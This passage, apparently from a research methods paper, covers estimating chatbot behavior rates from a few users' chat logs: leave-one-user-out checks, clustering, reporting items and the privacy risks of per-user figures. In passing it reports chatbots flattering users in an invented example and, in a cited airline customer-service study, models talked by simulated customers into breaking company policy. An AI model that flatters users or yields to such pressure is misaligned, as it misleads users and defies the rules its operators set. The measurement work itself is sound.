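The researchers should publish the results both with and without P, rather than delete P, and describe what was unusual about that log. One in six users may have a rate near 40%, or only one in a thousand may, and a sample of six people is too small to tell which.

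The range of results from removing one user at a time is not a confidence interval, and a stable result doesn't rule out bias from how the users entered the study. The check can also miss the influence of two heavy users with similar rates, because at least one of them always remains. With 19 users, researchers can also try removing each of the 171 possible pairs.

Outsiders can't run this check on the published figures from the 19-user study. If the chatbot's share of messages was similar in every log, removing user 1 could lower the pooled rate of chatbots' romantic messages from 21.5% to nearly zero or raise it to about 31%.

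### What to report

The table lists what readers need to judge a rate from a few users' logs, and what the paper by Moore and colleagues provides.

| Item | What to state | In the 19-user study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Whose rate it is, over which messages and what period | User averages, though the abstract's wording suggests shares of all messages |
| Numbers at every level | Users, conversations, messages and model versions | Given, but the model is unknown for nine users |
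| Concentration | Share of messages from the largest one, two and five users | Readers can calculate it: 31%, 48% and 70% |
| Per-user rates | Positive and total messages for each user | Total messages only |
| ICC | A value for each behavior, with its uncertainty | Not given |
| Interval method | The unit treated as independent, and the critical value or bootstrap used | Users for some results, single messages for others |

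A study can report most of this in one sentence, such as this one for the earlier example of five users with 10,000 replies each: "The chatbot flattered the average user in 34% of its replies (95% t interval across five users: 12% to 56%; 50,000 replies, 20% from each user; ICC 0.14)."

Existing guidance covers parts of this list. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, such as 588 clusters and 9,622 questions for one reading test. Readers of a pooled rate from chat logs also need the effective number of users, which is only 6.5 in the 19-user study.

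Dubois and colleagues have written a guide to the whole process, from defining a question to using the results. They recommend plotting the data, comparing results with a baseline and using hierarchical models, and they warn against drawing conclusions from striking examples. They suggest looking for a behavior in single messages, in whole transcripts or across a collection of transcripts. Chat-log studies also need a level for the user, because one user may have supplied hundreds of transcripts. The guide leaves open how many labels people should check by hand.

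Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles: decide what the logs will be used to test, make sure nothing essential is missing from them, check the labels against human labels, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes. They advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

Their guidance is about testing AI agents, so tasks take the place of users. In their case study of simulated airline customer service, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. They then used 13 of the remaining tasks to compare how often simulated customers talked each model into breaking company policy. An interval for models' behavior with customers in general should be based on 13 clusters, one per task, however many times each model attempted them.

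### The privacy cost of per-user figures

Reporting rates for each user would let readers check almost everything else on the list, but with so few people it can also expose individuals. Moore and colleagues replaced names, phone numbers and other identifying details with fake ones, and are not releasing the full logs. However, their paper gives each user's exact number of messages and, for five users, a gender and an age band. Three of those five are the only users listed with their combination of gender and age band. Another table summarizes what happened to each user, and some of the users have told their stories to the press.

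Someone who recognized a user and matched them to a row of rates could learn how often that user wrote about romance, suicide or violence. Publishing only the leave-one-user-out results wouldn't prevent this. In the invented example, the average is 10% with all six users and 4% without P, so P's rate must be 6 × 10% − 5 × 4% = 40%.

Adding random noise to the published figures to hide any one person's contribution works much better in large studies. One user's rate can shift an average over 19 users by up to 5.3 points, so the noise would have to be about that large. That is more than the standard error, which is 4.6 points if users' rates have a standard deviation of 20. With 1,000 users, the largest possible shift is 0.1 points, so much less noise is needed.

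Researchers can often publish less user data without losing much useful information. Readers can calculate a t interval for the user-average rate from just the mean, the standard deviation and the number of users. A list of users' rates in random order, with no other personal details, also shows whether one user is exceptional. To check a pooled rate, readers also need each user's log size, which researchers could round or share only with approved colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymization and this kind of restricted access for sensitive transcripts. For rare and sensitive behaviors, even an unlabeled list may reveal too much, and the number of affected users may be the safest figure to publish.

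Message labels need the same care, even when they are released without the text. Moore and colleagues list a dataset of the annotator's labels among the study's contributions, and Mehta and colleagues plan to publish a label for every message. If such a file shows which messages came from the same person, anyone can calculate that person's rates. The file would also let outsiders estimate the ICC and test how much each result depends on one user.

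Researchers should decide what to publish before they collect any logs, and tell donors which figures about them will appear. Relatives supplied some of the logs in the 19-user study, and in such cases the user may never have agreed to the donation or the publication.
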